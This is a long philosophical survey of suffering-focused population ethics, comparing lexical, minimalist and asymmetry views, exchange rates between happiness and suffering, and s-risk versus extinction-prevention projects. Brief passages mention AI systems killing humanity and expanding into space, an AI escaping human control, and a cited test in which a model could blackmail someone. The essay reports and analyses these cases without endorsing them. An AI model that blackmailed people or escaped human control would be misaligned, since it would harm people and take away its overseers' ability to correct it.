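People seem to accept some suffering for the sake of pleasure in their own lives, as when they walk barefoot over hot sand to reach the sea. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) uses this example to distinguish trades within a life from trades between minds. Suppose a supercomputer could spend 10% of its capacity on painful moments of walking on hot sand and 90% on delightful moments of swimming, with no memory or anticipation connecting them. It is much less obvious that anyone should run this program, since the minds in pain would not be the ones that enjoy the swim. Still, almost any future would contain some minds in mild pain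 and others enjoying themselves, and few people think this alone makes every future bad.

### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

A lexical view gives any amount of extreme suffering priority over any amount of lesser goods or harms. Such a view can claim that no amount of happiness outweighs a life of torment and, separately, that no amount of mild suffering is as bad as such a life.

The Center on Long-Term Risk supports the first claim by asking readers to choose between dying painlessly now and enduring a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss in a perfect virtual world. Some people would choose to die, and the Center doubts that those who would accept the torture are entitled to impose the same trade on anyone else. Someone who accepted it would almost certainly want to take back the decision during the torture but might be glad of it years later, and neither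 judgement is neutral. Knutsson and Vinding give more authority to the victim. In their view, someone who finds their suffering unbearable and does not accept that anything could outweigh it has a legitimate complaint against an outcome that includes it.

Ursula K. Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* also seems to support a lexical view. A city's happiness depends on keeping one child in misery, and some citizens leave when they learn of it. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with them because using the child this way is wrong, whatever the total value of the outcome. If the child lived in a distant country and rescuing her would destroy Omelas, Mogensen would no longer feel that the city's happiness was insufficient to outweigh her misery.

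In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, Vinding replies that the child's misery is far from the worst possible, so a lexical view could set its threshold at much worse suffering. Vinding also objects to the mention of destruction, which people may think is bad for other reasons. A fairer test would be to start with an empty world and ask whether to create both the city and the child.

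A lexical view that includes the first claim avoids the very repugnant conclusion. On this view, ten billion lives of torment together with 10^15 barely good ones are worse than no lives at all. Ten billion excellent lives are surely at least as good as none, so they are better than the mixed population. But such a view can accept Parfit's original conclusion, because nobody in that comparison has a life of torment.

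### Views on which nothing is good in itself

*Minimalist axiologies and positive lives* (Ajantaival, 2021) defends minimalist views, which rank outcomes only by how much of something bad they contain. The bad thing may be suffering, craving (as in Lukas Gloor's tranquilism), or frustrated preferences (as in Christoph Fehige's antifrustrationism). Happiness can still be valuable as a means, because happy people suffer less and may help others.

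The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates tranquilism with a thousand Buddhist monks who are meditating in perfect contentment. Their temple will collapse in ten minutes and kill them all, and nobody can prevent it. Someone could release a harmless drug that would make the monks euphoric until then. This might be kind, but it hardly seems important. By contrast, it would be terrible to turn a thousand people's mild suffering into agony.

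Critics suspect the example makes contentment look sufficient because the monks start out content. If they started out euphoric, losing that euphoria might seem bad. The Center accepts that this changes some people's reactions but thinks the monks would still be perfectly fine afterwards.

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, goes further and denies that any experience is better than neutral. Knutsson reports feeling mainly relief at moments others would call the high points of a life, and never anything worth calling positive. Many people describe their own experiences differently. Knutsson thinks the disagreement may be mainly about how we choose to classify experiences, which would leave little to argue about.

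One objection to minimalism is that it implies no life is worth living. Ajantaival answers that this follows only if we consider each life in isolation. A doctor's life, for example, can be very valuable because of the suffering it prevents. On an antifrustrationist view, a year with every preference satisfied is better in itself than a century with one frustrated preference, but someone who lives for a century can do far more for others.

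This answer works for individual lives but not for an entire future. An outcome in population ethics already includes everything that its inhabitants do for one another, so they have nobody outside it to help. A minimalist therefore can't consider any future better than an empty one, however wonderful it is.

### Making people happy or making happy people

One half of the Asymmetry is the claim that creating a happy life is at best neutral. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed it in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

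In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a traveller can fly to an empty planet and create a million happy beings, or fly to another planet and give a thousand miserable beings the means to live happily. Many people would help the thousand. But hardly anyone would create a million miserable beings to keep a thousand existing ones happy.

The philosopher Johann Frick explains the difference by comparing making people happy to keeping promises. If we make a promise, we have a reason to keep it, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. Similarly, we have reason to make people happy if they will exist, but no reason to create them so that they can be happy. If we know that a child's life would be miserable, creating the child is like making a promise we know we will break.

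In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding describes once rejecting this view for the sake of consistency. Vinding's reasoning was that if death is bad because it reduces the amount of conscious life, then failing to create a happy person should be bad for the same reason. Vinding now thinks death is bad because of the suffering and frustrated preferences it involves, which people who never exist don't have.

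The Asymmetry is hard to turn into a ranking. Suppose a couple could have a child at +50, a different child at +60, or no child. If adding either child is exactly as good as adding none, the two outcomes with a child must be equally good, even though the second child would be better off. We could avoid this by saying that adding a happy child is not better than, worse than, or exactly as good as adding none. But then a future with 10^35 happy lives and 10^25 terrible ones may be incomparable with an empty world rather than worse than it. Teruji Thomas has developed complete theories of the Asymmetry that also cover choices under uncertainty.

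Both versions avoid the very repugnant conclusion. If happy lives add no value, the barely good lives cannot compensate for the terrible ones. If adding happy lives makes a population neither better, worse, nor equally good, the larger population may be incomparable with the excellent one, but it is not better.

### Ten billion in agony or many more who are slightly unhappy

A view on which happiness can't outweigh suffering still needs a way to compare one kind of suffering with another. The reverse repugnant conclusion is that enough lives slightly below the neutral level are worse than a smaller population of terrible lives. For example, if welfare is simply added up, 10^15 lives at −0.01 (a total of −10^13) are 12.5 times as bad as ten billion lives at −80 (a total of −8×10^11).

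The same reasoning can determine which s-risk to work on. Suppose one project would prevent a dictatorship that torments 10^25 people, each with a welfare of −80, and another, with the same cost and chance of success, would prevent a digital economy of 10^30 workers, each at −0.01. The totals are −8×10^26 and −10^28, so the total view favours the second project by the same factor of 12.5. Strong negative utilitarianism also favours it if it adds up whole lives. Counting suffering double doesn't change the comparison, because it doubles both totals.

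Giving more weight to more severe suffering could reverse this ranking. If suffering at −80 counts a thousand times as much, the dictatorship becomes 80 times as bad as the digital economy. But the economy would again be worse if it had a hundred times as many workers. For someone who values happiness, lowering the neutral level by 0.02 units would remove the reason to prevent these workers from existing.

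Mogensen notes that the economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson do not see why the reverse conclusion is repugnant. Someone who accepts adding up welfare across lives in the original repugnant conclusion may well accept it here too. But the reverse conclusion is harder to accept if ordinary lives in prosperous countries are at about +1, as Tännsjö suggested. A life at −0.01 would then be only about one unit worse than those ordinary lives, yet enough such lives would together be worse than ten billion lives of unbroken agony.

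### What follows from rejecting the reverse conclusion

Suppose we judge that ten billion tormented lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Mogensen shows that this judgement comes close to implying a lexical view, if we can compare all populations and our rankings are transitive and separable (unaffected people make no difference to them).

The first step is to show that if ten billion tormented lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones, then even one tormented life must be. If one were no worse than a million slightly bad lives, two would be no worse than two million, and ten billion would be no worse than 10^16, which contradicts the premise.

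The second step adds the premise that, for any group of happy people added to the world, adding some number of slightly bad lives with them would make the world worse overall. One tormented life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives together. Adding that life with the happy people would therefore also make the world worse, however many happy people there are.

Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion but examines what we would have to accept to avoid it. Even if some populations are incomparable, the argument still implies that enough tormented lives, perhaps ten billion, can outweigh any amount of happiness. Ten billion would be one in a billion billion of an estimated 10^28 future people.

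We could instead say that ten billion tormented lives and a vast number of slightly bad ones are incomparable. But if we keep the other premises, we must then accept that the immediate end of all sentient life would not be worse than a future with enough tormented people, even if everyone else in it flourished. Accepting the reverse repugnant conclusion avoids these results.

The remaining option is to reject the second premise and hold that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones could outweigh them. Lexical total utilitarianism does this by giving each life two numbers. The first measures deep goods such as autonomy and meaning, and the second measures more trivial goods. We compare populations by the total of the first number and use the total of the second only to break ties.

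An excellent life might have the value (1, 50), a life of torment (−1, −80), a slightly good life (0, 0.01) and a slightly bad life (0, −0.01). On this theory, the very repugnant conclusion is false because slightly good lives can never compensate for torment. The reverse conclusion is also false because slightly bad lives never affect the first total. But two excellent lives outweigh one life of torment, so the theory can still favour a future in which a few people suffer terribly. Someone who rejects only these two conclusions therefore does not have to hold a suffering-focused view.

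The premise about happy people also affects how we judge the world today. Mogensen notes that about 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, along with vastly more wild fish and insects. If most of their lives are slightly below neutral, their numbers could make the world bad on balance, unless the best human lives are good in a way that such numbers cannot outweigh.

### The sequence argument

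Lexical views, including lexical total utilitarianism, need a break somewhere between torment and mild discomfort. The sequence argument attacks this break with three premises:

1. For any number of people who suffer at one level, there is some larger number who suffer slightly less and whose situation is worse overall.
2. A finite series of slight reductions leads from torment to mild discomfort.
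3. The relation "worse than" is transitive.

Suppose we start with ten billion lives at −80. Each step makes each life's suffering a tenth less severe and multiplies the number of people by ten, or by more if needed to make the outcome worse. After 86 steps there are at least 10^96 people, each at about −0.009. If every step makes the outcome worse, the final population is worse than the first, which is the reverse repugnant conclusion again.

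A defender of lexical priority can deny the first premise at some point in the series. There may be a threshold at which suffering becomes unbearable and a person would give up everything to end it. Crossing it could matter enormously even if the pain increases only slightly. But the view then implies that one person's suffering just beyond the threshold is worse than that of any number of people just short of it, even though their experiences are almost the same.

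The first premise must fail somewhere even if, as may seem more plausible, unbearability comes in degrees and lexical priority holds only between clearly unbearable and clearly bearable suffering. Otherwise, the series would show that enough clearly bearable suffering is worse than clearly unbearable suffering. By the first step of Mogensen's argument, the premise cannot fail only for large groups unless we give up separability or allow some populations to be incomparable. If a million people suffering at one level is worse than any number suffering at the next, the same must be true of one person.

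Another reply is that a large population with slightly milder suffering may be neither better nor worse than the one before it, in which case the series argument fails without a sharp threshold. Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed this for the corresponding argument about happy lives. Arrhenius and Stefánsson respond that a different sequence, based on weaker assumptions, still leads to the repugnant conclusion. To block it in a principled way, Hájek and Rabinowicz would have to treat inequality as implausibly bad, so that one population might be no worse than another of the same size in which everyone is better off. Late in life, Parfit also relied on imprecise comparisons, and Fanciullo argues that his solution still implies a version of the repugnant conclusion. A defence of lexical priority for suffering would have to avoid similar problems with bad lives.

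The last reply rejects the third premise, transitivity. Mogensen cannot take this option seriously, and it exposes people to the cycle of losing trades described earlier.

Risk causes a further difficulty, which Mogensen credits to Huemer. If one life of torment matters more than any amount of mild suffering, a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing such a life seems to take priority over curing every headache on Earth for certain. Lexical views need a special rule for small probabilities to avoid this.

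### A near-perfect paradise and a small hell

Someone who finds lexical thresholds too strange might go back to strong negative utilitarianism, which adds up suffering and gives happiness no weight. Suppose 10^15 people live in bliss, apart from one brief and slightly unpleasant experience each, which counts as −0.01. Their suffering sums to −10^13. Ten billion lives of pure torment, at −80 each, sum to only −8×10^11. Strong negative utilitarianism therefore ranks the ten billion tormented lives above the 10^15 blissful ones.

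In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comparing repugnant conclusions*, Vinding accepts that this is implausible and treats it as a good reason to give extreme suffering lexical priority. Vinding also warns that critics often describe the example misleadingly. A pinprick during intense pleasure might only reduce the pleasure from 100 units to 90, which involves no suffering. The objection works only if each person has a moment that is bad overall.

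Vinding then offers a parallel case against classical utilitarianism. In it, a trillion people are as happy as possible except for one moment of slightly less intense pleasure. Creating ten billion lives of torment would somehow perfect that moment and add one unit to each happy life. The gain of 10^12 units exceeds the loss of 8×10^11, so a classical utilitarian should create this hell, even though nobody was suffering before. In the first case, choosing hell at least spares a vast number of people some suffering.

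The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson* cites surveys in which people weigh suffering more heavily than happiness, especially when they judge possible worlds. This suggests many people would share Vinding's reaction. But both cases depend on adding up tiny amounts across enormous populations, and someone who distrusts that method can reject both verdicts without deciding which is worse.

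Lexical priority for extreme suffering solves the problem of the small hell, but does not by itself make the paradise better than nothing. The philosopher Thomas Hurka objects that negative utilitarianism implies we should create no world rather than one with billions of ecstatic people and a single brief toothache. A minimalist with a lexical threshold must accept that ranking, but someone with a lexical view who also values happiness can reject it, because a toothache is far short of the threshold.

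| View | Very repugnant conclusion | Reverse repugnant conclusion | Small hell better than near-perfect paradise | Paradise with one toothache better than an empty world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering at double weight | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strong negative utilitarianism | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lexical priority for torment, happiness also counts | No | No | No | Yes |
| Lexical priority for torment, happiness has no value | No | No | No | No |
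| Asymmetry, happy lives add exactly nothing | No | Yes | No | Equally good |

The lexical view that also values happiness gives the results most people would want in all four columns, but its defenders have to answer the sequence argument. The view also ranks a paradise below an empty world if a single inhabitant has a life of torment.

### Whether it would be better if nobody existed

Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. Negative utilitarianism would therefore require the ruler to use it, but Smart thought doing so would clearly be wicked.

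Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarians have the same kind of problem. They hold that an act is right if no alternative would produce a greater sum of happiness minus suffering. This implies that it would be right to kill everyone on Earth and replace them with sentient machines whose total wellbeing would be slightly higher, even if the machines also suffered more than we do. It also implies that it would be right to kill the inhabitants of a paradise without suffering and replace them with slightly happier beings. Knutsson finds this harder to accept than Smart's case, since killing to prevent harm is usually less objectionable than killing to create extra happiness.

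Utilitarians of both kinds can reply that such killing would almost never have the best results in practice, and can recommend that people develop a character that would never consider it. Knutsson argues that these replies help both theories about equally. That argument is a good answer to a traditional utilitarian who uses Smart's example, but not to someone who thinks that rights forbid the killing in all these cases.

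Suffering-focused views can include such rights too. Ajantaival's *Minimalist Axiologies* lists versions based on duties, virtues and care that would oppose killing. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) revises negative utilitarianism so that it does not require us to end all sentient life. This version counts people's frustrated need for autonomy as well as their suffering. If helping some people would frustrate the needs of others, it calls for a fuller ethical analysis instead of an automatic verdict.

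But an outcome can be better even if nobody is permitted to bring it about. Mogensen thinks the greatest drawback of the claim that no happiness can outweigh a life of torment is that it seems to support extinction. Vinding points out that this claim compares torment only with good lives. Someone could add that violent death, or the frustrated wish to go on living, is comparably bad. This may be enough to avoid supporting extinction if the future will contain only a little torment, but it makes hardly any difference if the future will contain 10^25 tormented people, because killing everyone alive today would harm only about eight billion.

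Vinding also questions whether an empty world would be bad at all. When people imagine extinction, they may think of mass killing, but extinction could also happen because everyone freely decided not to have children. Evolution may have given us a bias towards existence that makes an empty world seem worse than it is. The opposite intuition may be biased too, since people who spend a lot of time thinking about torture may underestimate how much good lives matter. These possible biases don't show which intuition is correct.

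Even someone who would prefer an empty world has reasons to want humanity to survive. Without humans, wild animals would go on suffering, and another species might eventually colonise space and treat its victims worse than humans would. If humanity survives, it might learn to prevent suffering on Earth and elsewhere, but it might also spread suffering to other planets, so the overall effect is uncertain. Knutsson adds that AI, perhaps the most likely cause of human extinction, probably would not leave the universe empty. An AI that killed everyone might expand into space for resources and create far more sentient beings than it had destroyed, so even a strict negative utilitarian has a strong reason to prevent AI from causing human extinction.

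## How the exchange rate between happiness and suffering changes the ranking

Many people's views fall somewhere between classical utilitarianism and strong negative utilitarianism. We can describe such a view by its exchange rate, k, the number of units of happiness needed to balance one unit of suffering. A classical utilitarian has a k of 1, and someone who counts suffering double has a k of 2. Someone who gives torment lexical priority has no finite k for torment.

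The Center on Long-Term Risk uses the exchange rate to work out who should want to prevent extinction. If a surviving future contains, on average, H units of happiness and S units of suffering, its value to someone with exchange rate k is H − kS. By their own values, raising the chance of survival is therefore good only if H ÷ S is greater than k. This assumes that extinction has a value of zero because it leaves nothing behind.

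We have to average H and S separately before taking their ratio. Suppose two futures are equally likely. One contains 1,000 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and the other contains 1 unit of happiness and 1,000 of suffering. The expected amounts of happiness and suffering are both 500.5, so the ratio is 1, and survival is bad by the standards of anyone whose k is above 1. If we averaged the ratios of the two futures instead (1,000 and 0.001), we would get about 500, and survival could look good even to someone with a k of 100.

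Althaus and Gloor's future has 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones. If the happiness is as intense as the suffering, the ratio of happiness to suffering is 10^10, so this future is worse than an empty one only if k is above 10^10. If each unhappy being suffers a million times as intensely as each happy being enjoys life, the future is worse than an empty one if k is above 10,000.

### An invented choice between two projects

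An invented example shows how k affects a choice between survival work and s-risk work. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. If it survives, there is a 98% chance of a good future, worth 1, and a 2% chance of a bad one. The bad future has as many lives as the good one, and its suffering is as intense as the good future's happiness, so it is worth −k. Extinction is worth zero.

Project A raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%. The expected value of surviving is 0.98 − 0.02k, so Project A is worth 0.01 × (0.98 − 0.02k).

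Project B leaves the chance of survival at 80%. Given survival, it moves one percentage point of probability from the bad future to an empty one, perhaps by making a faulty AI shut down before it creates minds that suffer. The project is worth 0.8 × 0.01 × k, or 0.008k.

| k | Value of Project A | Value of Project B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0096 | 0.0080 |
| 2 | 0.0094 | 0.0160 |
| 10 | 0.0078 | 0.0800 |
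| 49 | 0 | 0.3920 |
| 100 | −0.0102 | 0.8000 |

Project B overtakes Project A when k is about 1.2. Project A becomes harmful when k is above 49, the ratio of expected happiness to expected suffering (0.98 ÷ 0.02). Between these values, both projects do good, but B does more. Someone who gives suffering only slightly more weight than happiness would fund B first, but they would have to give it far more weight to object to A.

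The projects also affect each other's value. Once Project B has halved the chance of the bad future, Project A is harmful only if k is above 98. Funding both is worth 0.0098 + 0.0079k, which is positive for every k. It also lowers the overall probability of the bad future from 1.6% to 0.81%. Someone with a k of 150 would rather fund B alone, but would still prefer funding both to funding neither.

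### Changing the assumptions

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | B overtakes A when k is about | A is harmful when k is above |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.2 | 49 |
| B replaces the bad future with the good one | 0.22 | 49 |
| B achieves a tenth as much for the same money | 9.8 | 49 |
| The bad future contains ten times as much suffering | 0.12 | 4.9 |
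| The neutral level is one unit higher (good lives at +2, bad lives at −2) | 0.40 | 16 |
| Extinction leaves an AI behind, with a 5% chance of the bad future | 1.3 | Never |

If Project B leads to the good future, it is better than A even for a classical utilitarian (0.016 versus 0.0096). The ranking therefore depends on what replaces the bad future. A safeguard that only shuts down a faulty AI is worth half as much to a classical utilitarian as one that also gets the AI to do what people intended.

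The difficulty of each project affects which one to fund first, but not whether A is harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that if people who care about both happiness and suffering control the future, they could create more happiness than the suffering that s-risk work could be expected to prevent. It replies that creating vast happiness without vast suffering is like hitting a bullseye, and that steering away from the worst outcomes may be easier. This is a reason to prefer B over a project to build a utopia, but a weaker reason to prefer B over A, because A only has to keep humanity alive.

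The neutral level matters most if the good lives are only modestly good. If the good lives are at +2 and the bad ones at −2, raising the neutral level by one unit moves them to +1 and −3, which halves the value of the good future and makes the bad one 50% worse. If the lives were at +80 and −80, the same change would lower the point at which A becomes harmful only from 49 to about 48.

In the last row, humanity dies out but leaves behind an AI that might create suffering. Suppose this AI has a 5% chance of producing the bad future and otherwise produces nothing good or bad. Surviving humans have a 2% chance of producing the bad future, so preventing extinction reduces expected suffering and also makes the good future more likely. Project A is now worth 0.01 × (0.98 + 0.03k), which increases with k. The same person could therefore oppose work against pandemics and support work against extinction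 caused by AI.

If suffering has lexical priority, no value of k describes the choice. When extinction leaves nothing behind, Project A raises the probability of the bad future from 1.6% to 1.62%. If the suffering in that future is bad enough to count as torment, B ranks above A however little B achieves, unless the view has a special rule for small probabilities.

### How much happiness to expect

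Published estimates of the real ratio are few and rough. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that some prominent effective altruists have put it at 1,000,000 to 1 in conversation. The Center considers this far too high. It thinks the ratio is above 1, and plausibly quite a bit larger, but gives no number.

If the chance of the bad future in the example were one in a million, the ratio would be about a million. A project that eliminated the bad future would then be better than Project A only if k were above about 12,000, so even people who count suffering a thousand times as heavily as happiness should put survival first. If the ratio were 10 instead, they should not want to raise the chance of survival at all, unless extinction would lead to something worse.

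The Center adds that a ratio means little unless we know the exchange rate used to calculate it. In its own discussion, the Center treats extreme happiness and extreme suffering as about equally important. Without a rule like this, we can't say how many hours of joy equal an hour of agony in quantity. Someone might also count the same conviction twice, by recording an hour of torture as 1,000 units because it matters so much and then multiplying by a k of 1,000 for the same reason.

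Optimists point out that nearly everyone wants more happiness and less suffering, and that technology has already made many human lives better. They can add that people who try to create happiness will probably create far more of it than an indifferent civilisation would create suffering as a by-product. The Center answers that technology has so far made things worse for farmed animals, despite most people's good intentions. It also suspects that people underestimate future suffering because it is unpleasant to think about, and because hoping for a great future fits their wish to survive. These biases are a reason to distrust high estimates of future happiness relative to suffering, but we can't work out the correct estimate from them.

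The Center's strongest argument is that unforeseen possibilities can sharply lower the expected ratio of happiness to suffering. Suppose a forecaster is 99% sure of a model in which the future contains a million units of happiness and one unit of suffering, and sees a 1% chance that it contains half a million units of each. Expected happiness is then 995,000 units and expected suffering about 5,001, so the ratio is only about 199. To keep the ratio close to a million, the forecaster would have to be almost certain of the model.

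How far the ratio falls depends on what happens when the model is wrong. If the other 1% of futures were small, with 1,000 units each of happiness and suffering, the ratio would still be about 90,000. The argument is therefore strongest for people who think a very large civilisation could go badly wrong.

An indifferent AI could also create happy minds by accident, and their happiness might balance the accidental suffering. The Center replies that the things people value highly are complex, so fewer arrangements of matter would contain them than would contain severe suffering. Few people would care much, for example, whether a disembodied mind appeared by chance and felt a few seconds of bliss. But someone who values any pleasure has no reason to count simple pain and leave out simple pleasure, so they would expect accidental happiness and suffering to be more nearly balanced.

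### Whether anyone can measure intensity

To calculate the ratio, we would need to know how intense each experience is and where the neutral point lies, on a scale that works for every kind of mind. People can rate their own pain from 0 to 10, but one person's 8 may be another's 5. Experimenters can measure how much food an animal will give up to avoid a shock, but they can't tell from this how its pain compares with a human's.

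Williams (2026) notes in *Do bots feel bad?* that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain encodes pleasure and displeasure along a single dimension with a zero point or along two separate ones. If there are two, someone has to decide how much pleasure counts as equal to a given amount of pain, and the meaning of k depends on that decision.

Researchers have begun to measure what they call functional pleasure and pain in language models, meaning internal states that play the role of pleasure and pain whether or not the model feels anything. In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren and colleagues (2026) showed 56 models pairs of conversations, presented as ones the model had taken part in, and asked which had made it happier or less sad. They used the choices to score each experience and estimated a zero point between good and bad experiences. Larger models gave more consistent answers, and models tried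 to end bad experiences when they had the chance. The models also rated single experiences from 1 to 7, and these ratings agreed only moderately with the scores, with an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models.

Scores of this kind measure how reliably a model prefers one experience to another, not how intense either experience is. A person would choose no itch over a mild itch every time, but that doesn't make the itch severe. Each model's scores also have their own unit, so a score of −2 might mean different things for two models, and neither score has a known equivalent in a human or a hen.

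Williams doubts that such experiments have found functional pleasure and pain, rather than preferences, beliefs about emotions or role-play. One of these studies, by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, identified patterns of activity for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main dimension along which these patterns varied had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The model's activity shifted along this dimension when a user claimed to have taken a larger and more dangerous dose of a painkiller.

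But the model used the same patterns for the emotions of users and fictional characters as for its own, so the patterns might represent emotions in the conversation without the model having any. Its behaviour also didn't clearly depend on whether an emotion was pleasant or unpleasant. In a test where the model could blackmail someone, strengthening either the "happy" or the "sad" pattern made blackmail less likely.

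*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) is more optimistic about measurement. It proposes checking whether several measures agree and whether a state predicts a model's behaviour outside the situation that produced it. For models trained to have better or worse functional welfare, it also proposes comparing them with the original model after the same conversation to see whether they still differ. A state that passed these tests would help predict what a model will do, but we would still not know whether the model felt anything or how to compare its worst state with human agony.

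Knutsson notes that new kinds of beings might be able to suffer more intensely than any can now, and others expect digital minds to be able to feel much greater pleasure. If the suffering in the bad future is ten times as intense as the happiness in the good one, anyone with a k above 4.9 would judge Project A harmful. If the happiness is ten times as intense as the suffering, the threshold is 490. Digital minds could make up most of the future population, and nobody yet knows which threshold is closer to the truth.

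### A stricter limit on preventing extinction

Knutsson reaches a stricter conclusion about survival work without using an exchange rate. He starts from the ethics of risk, arguing that exposing someone to danger needs a justification even if no harm results. This is hardest to justify when the possible harm is extreme, the person in danger has not agreed to it, and someone else decides and benefits. A hermit with no family does little wrong by risking drowning to enjoy a swim, but risking another person's life to make a fortune for oneself is much worse.

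Efforts to prevent extinction can have all these features, since the victims of a bad future would have been put at risk for other people's benefit. Those who decide to prevent extinction may also be partly trying to save their own lives. Knutsson concludes that people should generally try to prevent extinction only in ways that reduce, or at least do not increase, the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. Preventing great wars, improving political institutions and building some safety mechanisms for AI would probably qualify.

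Knutsson still counts the deaths in an extinction as billions of personal disasters. But Knutsson sees the absence of future happy people as no more a further disaster than the absence of life on some distant planet.

In the original example, Project A breaks Knutsson's rule for any value of k, because it slightly raises the probability of the bad future. Projects A and B together satisfy the rule, so whether it forbids A depends on whether we judge the projects separately or together. A also satisfies the rule if it prevents an AI from killing everyone and then creating more suffering than humans would.

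One objection is that almost anything that saves lives slightly increases the risk of future suffering. Knutsson accepts that saving someone who will have descendants makes possible whatever harm those descendants face. The answer is that many ways of helping people create relatively little risk, such as treating an older person's chronic joint pain. But if a little risk is acceptable for a good enough reason, we have to decide how much risk is acceptable and how good the reason must be. That decision again requires an exchange rate, though the rate might vary with who consented and who benefits.

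Another objection is that most people think it is permissible to have children, even though this exposes the children to the risk of a terrible life without their consent. Knutsson can reply that the child who faces the risk is also the one who may enjoy a good life, which is not true of the victims of a bad future.

Knutsson expects the main objection to s-risk work to be that something else is more important. For a classical utilitarian, giving up Project A loses 0.0096 units of expected value to avoid an extra 0.02 percentage points of risk. Knutsson thinks such a loss is not a disaster, because a future without extra happy people contains nothing bad. People who disagree with him about that will probably disagree about the rule too.

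### Risking human survival for happy AIs

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, worries about people who would accept too much risk for the sake of future happiness. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he argues that total utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. The total view would favour giving resources to an AI rather than a human if the AI could get more pleasure from them.

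The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such AIs "super-beneficiaries". They describe a compromise in which these AIs get 99.99% of all resources and humans keep the rest. Hendrycks replies that nobody can control the future precisely enough to guarantee humans their share. If the public votes to limit the power of AI, employees who think that AIs have better values than voters might release the AIs anyway and accept some risk that humans die out.

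The appeal of this gamble depends on k. In another invented example, humans can keep control and have a future worth 1, or hand control to AIs and die out. Handing over control has a 50% chance of producing 1,000 units of AI happiness, a 1% chance of producing 1,000 units of AI suffering, and otherwise produces nothing. The expected value is 500 − 10k. A classical utilitarian would hand over control, but anyone with a k of 50 or more would not. A larger AI population would make the gamble more attractive to the classical utilitarian and worse for anyone with a k above 50.

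It is unclear how many people in the AI industry would accept such a gamble. Hendrycks cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs will be morally superior and make the universe better. Critch estimates that another 5% are comfortable with it because they think AIs will be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates, and much of the other evidence concerns links between AI companies and effective altruism. Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of the people with these links would endorse human extinction, but thinks they might still take risks that could lead to it.

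*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum post that shared the essay, calls it well informed and urges effective altruists to have an answer ready. A utilitarian could answer that an AI that escapes human control would pursue its own goals, which might not include anyone's happiness, and that AIs might feel nothing or have bad lives. These possibilities could lead a utilitarian to want humans to stay in control for a long time, even with a k of 1.

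Utilitarians can also reply that an unwelcome conclusion does not make a principle false. Impartial concern for everyone's wellbeing would have required slaveholders to free the people they enslaved, and slaveholders would not have welcomed that either. But this reply does not show that impartiality is right about AIs, and someone could accept impartial concern for existing beings without thinking it good to replace them with happier ones.

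As an alternative, Hendrycks proposes Eigenism, a theory that people should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected. It would give humans reason to treat AIs well but not to let AIs replace them. Two people could rank the same futures differently without either being mistaken, because they are connected to different beings.

*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a reply to an earlier paper on Eigenism, objects that the theory divides a fixed amount of concern among everyone who exists. Eigenism therefore has the same problem as the average view with cases like Parfit's Hell Three.

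Under Eigenism, concern for each copy of a mind also shrinks as the number of identical copies grows. Hendrycks considers this an advantage, because deleting 999 of 1,000 identical AIs then seems more like closing browser tabs than killing 999 people. But the same rule implies that torturing a million exact copies of a digital mind is hardly any worse than torturing one. Since software is easy to copy, an s-risk could consist largely of such copies, and under Eigenism it would then be little worse than the torture of a single mind.

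## Acting without knowing which population ethics is right

Few people are certain of one exchange rate, or even of one population axiology. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is correct. DiGiovanni gives an argument that moral uncertainty favours work on s-risks, even for people who find other views more convincing than suffering-focused ones. Severe suffering is bad on almost every moral view, but moral views differ on what is good. Someone who wants to do well whichever view is correct should therefore prevent severe suffering, even if something else matters more on most views.

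It is hard to deny that severe suffering is bad, other things being equal. But on the total view, stopping the whole digital civilisation described earlier would do great harm, because it would also prevent 10^30 mildly happy lives. The different views of population ethics agree in supporting projects that make the victims better off, or that prevent futures with hardly anything good in them.

Disagreement about what is good also matters less than the argument suggests. Extinction would probably kill about eight billion people, and nearly every view counts that as bad, whatever the view implies about people who might have lived later. Survival work therefore has broad support too, though not as broad as s-risk work. In the example with Projects A and B, survival work (A) did harm if k was above 49, while s-risk work (B) did good for every positive k.

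But wide approval doesn't make something a priority. Curing one headache, for example, is good on almost every view. A classical utilitarian approves of Project B but thinks Project A would do 20% more good, so we need a rule for deciding when to accept that loss.

### Rules for choosing under moral uncertainty

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) compare several rules using the example of Kira, who is ordering dinner. She has 40% credence (confidence) that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates such as pigs matters too, 10% that the welfare of all animals matters, including clams, and 20% that eating pork is always forbidden. She would enjoy a pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry.

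If Kira follows the theory she thinks most likely, she orders the pie, although she is 60% confident that this is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which she thinks has a 50% chance of being permissible. Neither rule depends on how much is at stake. She would lose only a little pleasure by ordering the curry, while the other dishes might involve serious wrongs, so a rule that took the stakes into account would plausibly favour the curry.

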